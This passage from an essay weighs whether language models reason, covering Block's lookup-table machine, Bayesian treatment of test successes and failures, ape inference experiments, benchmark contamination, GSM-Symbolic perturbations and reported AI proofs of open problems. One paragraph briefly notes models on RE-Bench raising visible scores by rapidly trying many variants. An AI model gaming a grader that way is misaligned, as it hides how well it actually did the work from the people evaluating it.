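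He is right that the guarantee is missing, but people lack it too. About 60% of people accepted the valid conclusion in the conditional problem about the letter A and the number 4, so δ across the group would be about 0.4. If any δ above zero shows that a system doesn't reason, we have returned to the standard of never making a logical error.

The kernel also doesn't specify how the system gets from an input to an output, only how often each output follows each input. Block's table and a system that worked everything out could therefore have exactly the same kernel. A real model cannot be such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many for any machine to store a row for each. The network must compute its probabilities by a more compact method, which might be crude word association or might include something like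 the chaining rule. Højer acknowledges that the kernel is only implicit in the network's parameters, which obscures its structure. He doubts that this should change how we describe the model, since it is still trained to predict the most likely next token. But if reasoning is a kind of process, the description has to depend on the method the network learned.

### Whether the two explanations compete

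*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street, 2025) examines arguments of this type, which try to explain away a model's apparent mental abilities by citing how it works or how it was trained. It sets two conditions for showing that an explanation in mental terms is unnecessary. The explanation based on mechanism or training must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be the better of the two.

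Some people doubt that explaining a language model's output as "just predicting the next token" usually competes with explaining it in mental terms. If a woman picks up her umbrella, we can explain this by her belief that it will rain or by the activity of her neurons, and most people see no need to choose. A critic who thinks we must choose for language models has to either deny human thought on the same grounds or explain why the two cases differ.

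Facts about how a model was trained often don't rule out mental explanations of what it does either. Predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that training on broad data includes many tasks like these, so a model might learn to reason by learning to predict. But it might also learn to predict without reasoning. In their Socrates example, a model could supply the last word from memory because "Socrates is mortal" is such a common sentence.

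The debunking explanation is simpler, but simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It predicted the next token" fits any output, so it doesn't help anyone foresee what a model will get right. A critic might answer that it predicts fragile performance, such as solving a familiar puzzle but failing a slight variation. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial pattern matching. Token prediction is compatible with both superficial pattern matching and a general ability. The failures that Floridi and colleagues cite are therefore evidence against some models' abilities, but they would be equally strong evidence if nobody knew how the models generated text.

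*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a similar separation while claiming much less. It reports that models' confidence and the length of their explanations shifted systematically with a quantity the experimenters varied. Next-token prediction explains the mechanism, but knowing that mechanism would not have let anyone predict those shifts. The paper explicitly does not claim that the models have genuine cognition, so a finding can stand despite this objection without being evidence of reasoning.

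The word "just" causes some of the trouble. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) observes that a critic could equally have called a model just a number cruncher. People who call it a token predictor have already moved to a higher-level description, because the model's training objective makes that description correct too. The same thinking gives them a reason to try a still higher level and describe the model in terms of premises and conclusions. Experiments have to show whether that description would be equally informative.

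### Where the parallel with neurons may fail

The parallel with neurons answers one argument against reasoning in models, but it doesn't show that they reason. A hurricane can also be described at a low level, in terms of air molecules, and this is no reason to believe that it thinks. We have independent grounds for describing people in psychological terms, including a century of experiments and our own experience of working things out. We would need comparable grounds to describe models that way.

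"Next-word prediction" also runs together several facts, which have different human counterparts:

| Fact about a language model | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|
| It performs a vast number of multiplications | Neurons fire |
| It produces one token at a time | People speak one word at a time |
| Training rewarded it for predicting text | Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants |

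None of the facts about humans shows that people don't reason. But the comparison in the last row is weak in one respect. Training shaped language models to produce sentences that resemble the work of reasoners, whereas natural selection did not shape our ancestors to do so. We would ordinarily treat such sentences as evidence of reasoning.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept a version of this worry for consciousness. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences could produce such descriptions without having any experiences, so its training plausibly does compete with experience as an explanation of what it writes. The worry applies only partly to reasoning. A model can copy "because" and "therefore" as easily as "I am in pain", but copying the style of a solution is not usually enough to solve a new problem, because most text in that style would be wrong. The way models learn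 therefore weakens the evidence from fluent argument more than the evidence from correct answers to unfamiliar questions.

Some philosophers think that the low-level explanation rules out the psychological one even in people. If the woman's neurons are enough to make her arm move, her belief about the rain seems to play no part in causing the movement. Grzankowski and colleagues note that many philosophers would rather accept that the movement has two sufficient causes than deny that beliefs and desires make things happen. Someone who does deny this can reject a model's reasoning on the same grounds, but would have to reject human reasoning too.

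Another argument holds that a model's training history rules out mental abilities altogether. Emily Bender and colleagues, who nicknamed language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, argued that training on text never involves sharing thoughts with a listener, so the generated text cannot be based on any model of the reader's mind. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network might learn to represent readers' minds because this helps it predict what people write. It might also do so in later training, when it has to produce replies that people prefer. Cognitive science is also too young for anyone to be confident about which histories a mental ability requires.

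Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to models in a thin sense, but they do not conclude that models reason. They list "rational deliberation" with consciousness among the states that may require much more. Their reply therefore does not settle how much reasoning requires. If it requires only suitable steps from premises to a conclusion, a model could qualify without deliberating as a person does.

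### When a simulation is the real thing

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie accept much of what the sceptics say about how models work but still think that some models reason. They agree that the term "stochastic parrot" suited early language models but argue that it no longer suits reasoning models, partly because of how companies train them. After a model has learned to predict text, people rank its solutions to problems, or a program checks whether its answers are correct. Further training then makes the successful kinds of output more likely.

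This undermines a premise of the original objection, that training only adjusted the model to continue human text. Floridi and colleagues write that successive GPT models have gained nothing extraordinary apart from scale and broader data, but that description omits these later training stages. They are right that reasoning models still write one token at a time, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the written steps appear because training rewards them.

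Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that this ability can be purely behavioural. A model that writes out steps, builds on them and corrects its own mistakes has this ability, even if it learned by imitation.

Kempt and Lavie concede that unsuitable inputs easily cause the models to make mistakes, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They also concede that the models lack grounding, a connection between words and the things the words are about. A person can tell that two situations with similar descriptions would turn out differently, because she knows what causes what, but a model may treat them as alike. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people, most of the time, don't reason like Aristotle or the mathematician Terence Tao either. They rely on experience and rules of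 thumb, and we don't deny that they reason.

That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but if the definition is purely behavioural, it counts Block's table as reasoning. The phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" might exclude the table, since whoever filled it in did the intellectual work. But the definition would then depend on where the answers come from, so it would no longer be purely behavioural.

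Whether a simulation of something is also an instance of it depends on what the thing is. A simulated storm is not a storm, because a storm consists of actual wind and water. Calculation consists of getting from numbers to a result by suitable steps, whether brass wheels or a computer program carries them out. So a program that imitates an old mechanical adding machine, wheel by wheel, is calculating when it adds 17 and 25 to get 42, and a shopkeeper could use the result. Planning a route is similar, since a plan from a simulated navigator can get you home.

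Simulating the steps of an activity is different from imitating its outward signs. An adding machine carries out the steps of addition, but an actor playing a mathematician can copy a proof onto a blackboard without proving anything. "Simulated reasoning" could describe either. A model that carries out the steps of reasoning is reasoning by any definition that requires only the steps. A model that displays steps while getting its answer in some other way is more like the actor. Telling the two kinds of model apart takes evidence from experiments on reasoning traces and from the models' internal workings.

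If Boghossian is right that a reasoner must be responsible for its inferences, carrying out the steps isn't enough. Lack of grounding is a less convincing reason to deny that models reason. If all blargs are zimons and all zimons are green, then all blargs are green, and anyone can work this out without knowing what a blarg is. Grounding matters more when the question is about real things such as soup or car batteries. A reasoner without it may start from false premises and have no independent way to check them. That makes its reasoning less reliable but doesn't obviously stop it from being reasoning.

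### Not reasoning as people do

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is often sceptical of claims about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview published in August, introduces her as explaining why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans. She says the way these systems learn and reason is "just really different from the way humans do it". She also thinks they contain "emergent computations", procedures that nobody programmed and that researchers have yet to find and understand. These claims are compatible with the systems reasoning. Her remark about how they reason even implies that they do, though her wording in conversation is weak evidence of her position.

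In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she explains why she stresses the difference. People have bodies, seek out information, and care about the consequences of what they do, while a language model learns mostly by predicting text that others supply. Models also make errors that people would not, such as failing at an elementary sum after solving an advanced problem. She concludes that any internal models of the world these systems may have "are not like ours".

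To conclude that a machine does not reason because it does not reason as we do, we would need to show that the human feature it lacks is essential to reasoning. Differences in method are not enough to show this. One person multiplies 13 by 24 by adding 240 and 72, while another keeps doubling 24 and adds 24, 96 and 192. Both get 312, and both have multiplied. Reasoning also doesn't seem to require curiosity or caring, since a bored student who only wants to leave the exam can still work out a proof. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the same difficulty about belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but theorists disagree about whether something that never felt this discomfort could have beliefs.

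Errors that a person wouldn't make are a better reason to doubt that a model is reasoning, because they may show that it relied on a surface cue. But the evidence against reasoning is then the reliance on the cue, which would count equally against a person who did the same.

Mitchell applies this kind of caution to the unit distance problem. She thinks combining two unexpected ideas successfully is creative, but it reminds her of EURISKO, a program she dates to around the 1970s. She says EURISKO produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She doesn't know how many wrong paths OpenAI's model followed, or how it recognised the right one. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved the problem in one shot, which suggests that nobody was sorting its ideas as it worked. If the model chose its path based on what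 it had found so far, it meets Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning, even if its search was very unlike a mathematician's.

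## Why a correct answer does not prove reasoning, and how it can count as evidence

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem. Mitchell wanted to know how it found the right path, and nobody can tell that from the solution alone. It is tempting to skip her question and argue like this:

1. If a system reasons, it solves the task.
2. This system solves the task.
3. So it reasons.

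Concluding that a system reasons because it solved a task affirms the consequent, like concluding that soup was heated on a stove because it is hot. The cook may have used a microwave, and the system may have solved the task by recall, by luck or by picking up a cue in the wording. The system could still be reasoning, but solving the task doesn't guarantee it, even if every reasoner always solves the task.

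People rarely spell the argument out. They report that a model did well and then start calling it a reasoner. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found much the same habit in cognitive computational neuroscience, which uses computer models to explain how brains produce thought and behaviour. Researchers compare the activity inside an artificial neural network with people's brain scans. If the two match closely, some conclude that the network works as the brain does.

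As stated, the researchers' argument is valid: if a model matches the human data (P), it does what humans do (Q); this model matches the data; so it does what humans do. But Guest and Martin think nobody would defend the first premise if asked directly, because very different systems can produce matching data. Researchers could defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will match the data (Q → P). Inferring Q from P on that premise is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

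Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers count a match with human behaviour in a model's favour but hardly count a mismatch against it. For example, a network may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone changes the photograph in ways that no person can see. Researchers seldom conclude from this that the network is unlike a brain. They usually say that its training or design needs adjusting.

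Guest and Martin use two mantelpiece clocks to show what is wrong with inferring a mechanism from behaviour. The clocks have identical faces, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so you can't learn how one works by opening the other. Both show the time, and the clockwork one needs winding, but it doesn't follow that the digital one does too.

But both of these are clocks, since both keep time despite their different insides. People can likewise multiply by different methods. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method must be human to be genuine. They argue, however, that a model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums could not add, because it would have no way to deal with a sum outside the table.

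### A machine with every reply stored

Ned Block's machine is a table of this kind for conversation. Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute the idea that the capacity to give sensible replies is all there is to intelligence. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. Imagine that a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. The machine then works like this:

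1. A visitor types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The visitor types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine can go on like this for the whole hour, whatever the visitor types. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes came from one of the programmers.

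Block argues that the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" already leaves room for asking how someone produced a performance. He is answering the objection that we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do, so he has changed the meaning of the word. In his example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we stop giving Jones credit for the moves, and we don't need a new meaning of "intelligent" to do so.

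Another objection is that the machine would be too large to build. By Block's rough estimate, it would have to deal with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. Under that definition, anything with that capacity would have to be intelligent, including a machine that nobody could build.

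That reply works against the definition, but no real chatbot can be a complete table. A more realistic worry is a partial table, which covers the questions on a particular test and little else.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of his machine, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, someone who examined enough of its behaviour could tell this without looking inside it. Either way, an hour of good answers would not be enough to settle whether the machine is intelligent.

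### How much a success should change our minds

Scientists need arguments of this form because, as Guest and Martin acknowledge, abduction has the same logical structure. The mathematician George Polya thought that a version of the fallacy was a basic pattern of good reasoning, in which A implies B, B is true, and A therefore becomes more credible.

Polya's version needs one correction, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau make in Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* A result supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. Suppose trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, and they are running every 15 minutes today. That doesn't make it more likely that today is Monday if they run every 15 minutes on all the other days too.

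Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation. Let R be the hypothesis that a system reasons its way through a task, and suppose that the only alternative is that it uses a shortcut. If S is success, then:

P(R | S) = P(S | R) P(R) / [P(S | R) P(R) + P(S | shortcut) P(shortcut)]

Suppose P(R) and P(shortcut) are both 0.5, and a system that reasons succeeds with probability 0.9. If a shortcut would succeed with probability 0.8, a success raises belief in R only slightly, from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. If a shortcut would succeed with probability 0.1, a success raises belief in R to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The table includes two more cases and shows what happens if the system fails.

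| Chance that a shortcut succeeds | Belief in reasoning after a success | Belief in reasoning after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

The first row is the trains case. The model does equally well on the task in every row, so we can't tell from its score alone which row applies.

People who start from different beliefs can agree about a test and still disagree about whether the system reasons. If a sceptic starts by giving reasoning a 1% chance, and the model passes the test that shortcuts pass only 10% of the time, she should move to about 8%. A second success should move her to 45% and a third to 88%, provided the successes are independent. If the longest option in a multiple-choice test is always the right one, a model that has noticed this will get every question right, and its hundredth success is no more evidence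 of reasoning than its tenth.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values precisely. The calculation is still useful because it shows that anyone who cites a success as evidence of reasoning needs to say what shortcuts were available and how well they would have done.

Some critics hold that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless there is also a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as a connection between the system's words and the world. Their reason is that people easily see minds in machines. In the 1960s, for example, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that the critics' rule has absurd consequences when we express it in probabilities.

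For example, suppose a system has a 50% chance of having the theoretical feature, and nothing can have the ability without it. A system with the feature has a 60% chance of having the ability, which rises to 90% if it also passes a test. So before the test, the overall chance that the system has the ability is 30%. The rule requires that passing the test, taken alone, leave this at 30%. That is possible only if passing lowers the chance that the system has the feature to one in three, since 90% of a third is 30%. Failing the test would then have to make the feature more likely, but nobody thinks that failing a test of understanding is a sign of having what understanding requires. Rushing recommends dropping the rule. A critic can do that and remain cautious by supposing that shortcuts often succeed.

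### Failures that come from the test

The opposite mistake starts from a failure:

1. A reasoner would not fail this task.
2. This system failed it.
3. So it does not reason.

Unlike the argument from success, this one is logically valid. But its first premise is false for nearly every task, since people reason and still make mistakes. A critic could say instead that a reasoner would *probably* not fail, which is often true. The failure is then evidence, and its strength depends on the same comparison as before. In the table, one failure lowers the belief that the system reasons to 33% if shortcuts usually succeed and to 10% if they usually don't. The second figure is lower because a system that relies on a shortcut would nearly always fail that test, while one that reasons rarely would.

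A failure is even weaker evidence when the test itself may have caused it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives an example from research on infants. Babies apparently expect things to fall, because in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating with nothing under it than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. Yet they drop their favourite toys, which could look like ignorance of gravity but may simply be due to poor control of their hands.

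Machines can face similar obstacles. Some image-recognition networks confidently label patterns that look like meaningless noise to us as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". These odd labels make more sense given that such a network must choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a few labels to choose from, they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

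Language models can also fail for reasons of this sort. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three, one of which is that a test may demand an additional skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track someone's false belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

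A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. One experimental model, which can repeat an internal calculation before it answers, was asked to fill in the blank in a story about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. If it had been stopped early, it would have seemed unable to solve the problem. Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. It developed a general method that would have worked for new sums, but for a while the answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method.

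Comparisons between people and models can also be unfair because the two are tested under different conditions. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

The neuroscientists whom Guest and Martin criticise are quick to excuse a model's failures. According to Millière and Rathkopf, people who study language models usually do the opposite, readily doubting that a success shows competence but seldom doubting that a failure shows the lack of it. In both cases, the verdict depends largely on what the researcher believed beforehand.

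An excuse for a system's failure can be tested by removing the supposed obstacle. If the obstacle caused the failure, the system should then do better, and sometimes it doesn't. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a comparable case for machines. Nine image-recognition networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, or whether one enclosed the other. But all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. He concludes that those networks really differed from people, and that the result was not a side effect of the test.

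### Apes and cups

Psychologists who study animals can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, so they have learned to design tests on which rival hypotheses predict different choices. Tests of inference by exclusion are an example. If food is under cup A or cup B, and it isn't under A, then it is under B. In a test Josep Call gave to great apes in 2004, an experimenter hid food under one of two cups, showed the ape that one cup was empty, and let it choose. Apes can find the food this way.

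But an ape could also succeed by avoiding any cup it has seen to be empty. With two cups, this leaves only the right one. Both hypotheses predict the same choice, so no number of successes favours inference over avoidance.

Call later added a third cup. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) describes the experiment. Call hid food under one of two cups behind a barrier and left the third untouched on the table. Then he removed one of the pair, showing what was under it, and let the ape choose between the remaining two. If the removed cup was empty, an ape that infers should choose the other cup from the pair, while an ape that only avoids empty cups should have no preference, since the empty cup is gone. The apes preferred that other cup. When Call removed the cup with the food, they had no preference, so they weren't just drawn to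 cups he had handled behind the barrier.

This result weakens the avoidance hypothesis but doesn't rule out another rival explanation. Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have suggested that apes and young children can't represent two possibilities at once. On their view, an ape guesses that the food is under one particular cup, treats the guess as a fact, and changes it only when something contradicts it. Such an ape would pass the three-cup test, because if the cup it had guessed turned out to be empty, it would switch to the other cup in its pair.

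*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) tested this by offering chimpanzees a bet. A chimpanzee first chose one of two cups, one of which hid a whole grape. The experimenter then offered half a grape in place of the chosen cup. An animal that treats its guess as a fact should be as confident in it as in something it has seen. The chimpanzees were less confident in their guesses. On average, they took the half grape about 53% of the time when a screen had hidden which cup the grape went into, and about 11% of the time when they had watched.

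In a later experiment, the experimenter showed the chimpanzee what was under the cup it had not chosen, then removed that cup and its contents before offering the half grape. If the removed cup was empty, the whole grape had to be under the chosen cup and the chimpanzee should have kept it, but if the removed cup had held the grape, the chosen cup was empty and the half grape was the better option. The nine chimpanzees took the half grape about 13% of the time when the removed cup was empty and 71% of the time when it had held the grape, and six of them showed a reliable difference individually. Avoiding a cup they had seen was empty can't explain this, because that cup was gone when they made their choice.

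Jones and Call point out that even then, a chimpanzee might not deduce where the grape is. It might only think the grape is more likely to be under its cup, and choose accordingly. This matters for whether chimpanzees deduce, but less for whether they reason, since drawing a probable conclusion from evidence is also reasoning. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, argues that researchers need to distinguish logic from reasoning when they set standards for observing deduction.

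Failures on these tests are no easier to interpret. In one study with four cups and two pieces of food, when the experimenter revealed an empty cup, chimpanzees made the choice that exclusion requires only 48% of the time. The reason may simply be that tracking two items is harder than tracking one. Jones and Call doubt that this is the whole explanation, because infants who can track small sets also fail an easier version.

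### What benchmark scores leave open

Few benchmarks for language models receive this much care. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability. Most of his criticisms are reasons to think that shortcuts would have succeeded, though he does not put the argument in terms of probabilities.

Contamination is the most familiar way for a model to answer correctly without reasoning. Having seen test questions in training can help a model even if it hasn't memorised the answers, because it has learned what questions of that type look like. The science benchmark SciEval includes newly generated questions. GPT-4 scored 65% on its public physics questions but only 26% on the generated ones. Unless the generated questions were much harder, a good part of the first score came from familiarity.

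Companies also design models to do well on the benchmarks that attract attention. Fodor compares this with coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of how the person will do at anything else. Questions from the same benchmark often resemble each other, so models tend to get the same ones right. A thousand correct answers may therefore count as far fewer than a thousand independent successes.

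Fodor also objects that test designers assume a task requires the same abilities from a machine as from a person. FrontierMath's designers wrote that its new, very hard mathematics problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor answers that this may be true for people, but nobody has shown it for language models. Because the answers are numbers, the graders check only the result, and a model might reach it by a complicated but superficial rule of thumb. The objection applies even when models score well. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That score makes a crude shortcut less plausible, since it would have to work on nearly every problem, but the graders still saw only the answers.

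Fodor is less convincing about failures. He says that people make errors of execution because of limited memory or lapses of attention, whereas language models fail "for very different reasons", namely that they haven't learned the structure of the problem. That may be right in the cases he cites, many of which involve small changes to a question, but it is a hypothesis about each failure that researchers have to test against the obstacles Millière and Rathkopf describe. His conclusion that benchmark performance should not be used as a reliable indicator of general abilities is reasonable for the tests he examined, but it doesn't follow that success can never be strong evidence.

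### New proofs of old problems

In late 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid, but computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent, a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it, both with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial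 in the size of the grid.

The other example is the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a room about a vertical axis, every point on the axis stays on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operation of a certain kind (a bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space) similarly maps some smaller part of its space into itself. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves with a counterexample that the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

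Two of Fodor's objections don't apply to these results. As with the unit distance problem, the models can't have recalled a finished proof, because none existed. Lean and similar checkers also verify every step, not only a final number.

However, a proof checker examines only the text, so it would accept a correct proof from a mathematician, from Block's machine or from a monkey at a typewriter. Pure luck is too unlikely to be a plausible explanation. If a proof runs to 3,000 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, the chance of typing that exact proof at random is about 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁹⁷, and allowing for many different correct proofs would make little difference.

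A more plausible rival is a system that produces a great many attempts and relies on something else to sort them, as Mitchell says EURISKO did. Here, a proof checker would do the sorting. If each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, 50,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one correct proof. Fodor describes something similar on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research in which models could see their scores as they worked and improved them by rapidly trying many slightly different solutions. Mitchell's questions about wrong paths therefore apply to these proofs too, and we would also want to know how many other open problems the models tried without success.

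A system that relied heavily on trial and error could still be reasoning. If it used what it learned from a failed attempt to choose the next one, the whole process would be a search in Nwadike and colleagues' sense. If the attempts were unrelated and a checker simply kept the good one, the sorting would not be a search in that sense, but reasoning within the attempts might still explain why each had a realistic chance of success.

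Finding such a proof can be strong evidence of reasoning even though most mathematicians, who certainly reason, had not found one. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a system that reasons is to find the proof than one that relies on superficial patterns. Suppose the chances are 1 in 1,000 for the first and 1 in 1,000,000 for the second. The proof would then raise the probability that the system reasons from 50% to 99.9%. The second figure is a guess, but a critic who considers the proof weak evidence would have to argue that superficial patterns are nearly as likely as reasoning to produce a long, valid and previously unknown argument. That is hard to believe unless the critic can say which patterns they are.

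Fodor lists automated theorem proving, along with chess, among the things that systems without general intelligence can do. That is a good reason not to infer from a proof that a model has good sense about everyday matters or could run a business, but a poor reason to deny that it reasoned about the permanent. A chess program that knows only chess may still work out its moves. By Lawrence and Maasch's definition, an old-fashioned theorem prover is an exemplary reasoner because it applies its rules exactly.

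A flawless formal proof from a model is good evidence that some reasoning took place, but weak evidence that the reasoning followed the steps of the proof. Mathematicians often find a result by drawing pictures, trying special cases and following hunches, then write it up as a series of deductions. The write-up shows why the theorem is true but not how they came to believe it, and the same may hold for a model's proof.

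## Tests that change the problem to expose shortcuts

An experimenter can check whether a model's success on a school arithmetic problem was a fluke by posing the problem again with different numbers, which nobody can do with the question about the permanent. She can write as many new versions as she likes and choose them so that a solver who reasons would answer differently from one who relies on a shortcut. Call did this for apes by adding a third cup.

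She can change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the solver still gets the problem right, or change one that should matter and see whether the answer changes correctly. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that suits both tests. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as he did on Friday. How many kiwis does he have?

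| Change to the problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| Oliver becomes Sofia, and the kiwis become plums | 190 |
| 44 becomes 30, and 58 becomes 41 | 30 + 41 + 60 = 131 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis rolled into a river | 185 |
| Sunday's number is double Saturday's, not Friday's | 44 + 58 + 116 = 218 |

A model that has memorized the answer 190 from its training data will fail when the numbers change. The remarks about five kiwis are harder to handle with a shortcut. Subtracting every number in such a remark gives 185 both times, and ignoring all such remarks gives 190 both times. To get 190 for the small kiwis and 185 for the lost ones, a solver has to respond in some way to what the remark means. The cowboy riddle worked similarly. Having him ride out on Monday should have changed the answer, but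 models often replied as if the riddle's trick were still there.

### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh's team, mostly from Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 school maths questions that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question set. They kept the new numbers in roughly the old range so that harder sums wouldn't explain a worse score.

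The scores of all 25 models varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range, which suggests that some of those questions were in the training data. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, however, the drop from the original questions to the new ones was negligible.

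Anyone who makes mistakes will score differently on different sets of questions, though Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood the maths. If a pupil has an 80% chance of getting each question right, her scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04), and over 50 sets her best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points. So chance alone could explain a gap of 12 or 15 points in a model that gets about 80% right. The variation does show that models solved some versions of a question and failed others, because a model that always solved some types of question and always failed the rest would have scored nearly the same on every set.

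Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions longer by adding conditions. For example, a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute costs $36. If the price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes, the call costs 6 + 25 = $31. If it drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings that down to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and the drops got larger, which the researchers took as a sign of pattern matching. This is weaker evidence than the results from changing names, because the extra conditions make the problem harder, and a person who reasoned well would also make more mistakes on the longest version.

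The remark about the small kiwis doesn't change the calculation, yet both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added similar irrelevant remarks across their templates, every model they tested did worse. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and it fell significantly even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

The models' errors probably weren't just misunderstandings of why the small kiwis were mentioned. As with the soup, a listener might assume that the speaker had a reason, perhaps that Oliver threw them away. But that listener would presumably learn to ignore such remarks after seeing eight worked examples in which the right answer ignored one. When the researchers gave models such examples, Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

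These results are good evidence that the models relied partly on surface cues, such as a number next to a word like "smaller". Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and proposed that current language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. That claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's results, which were about as good with new names and numbers as with the original ones.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

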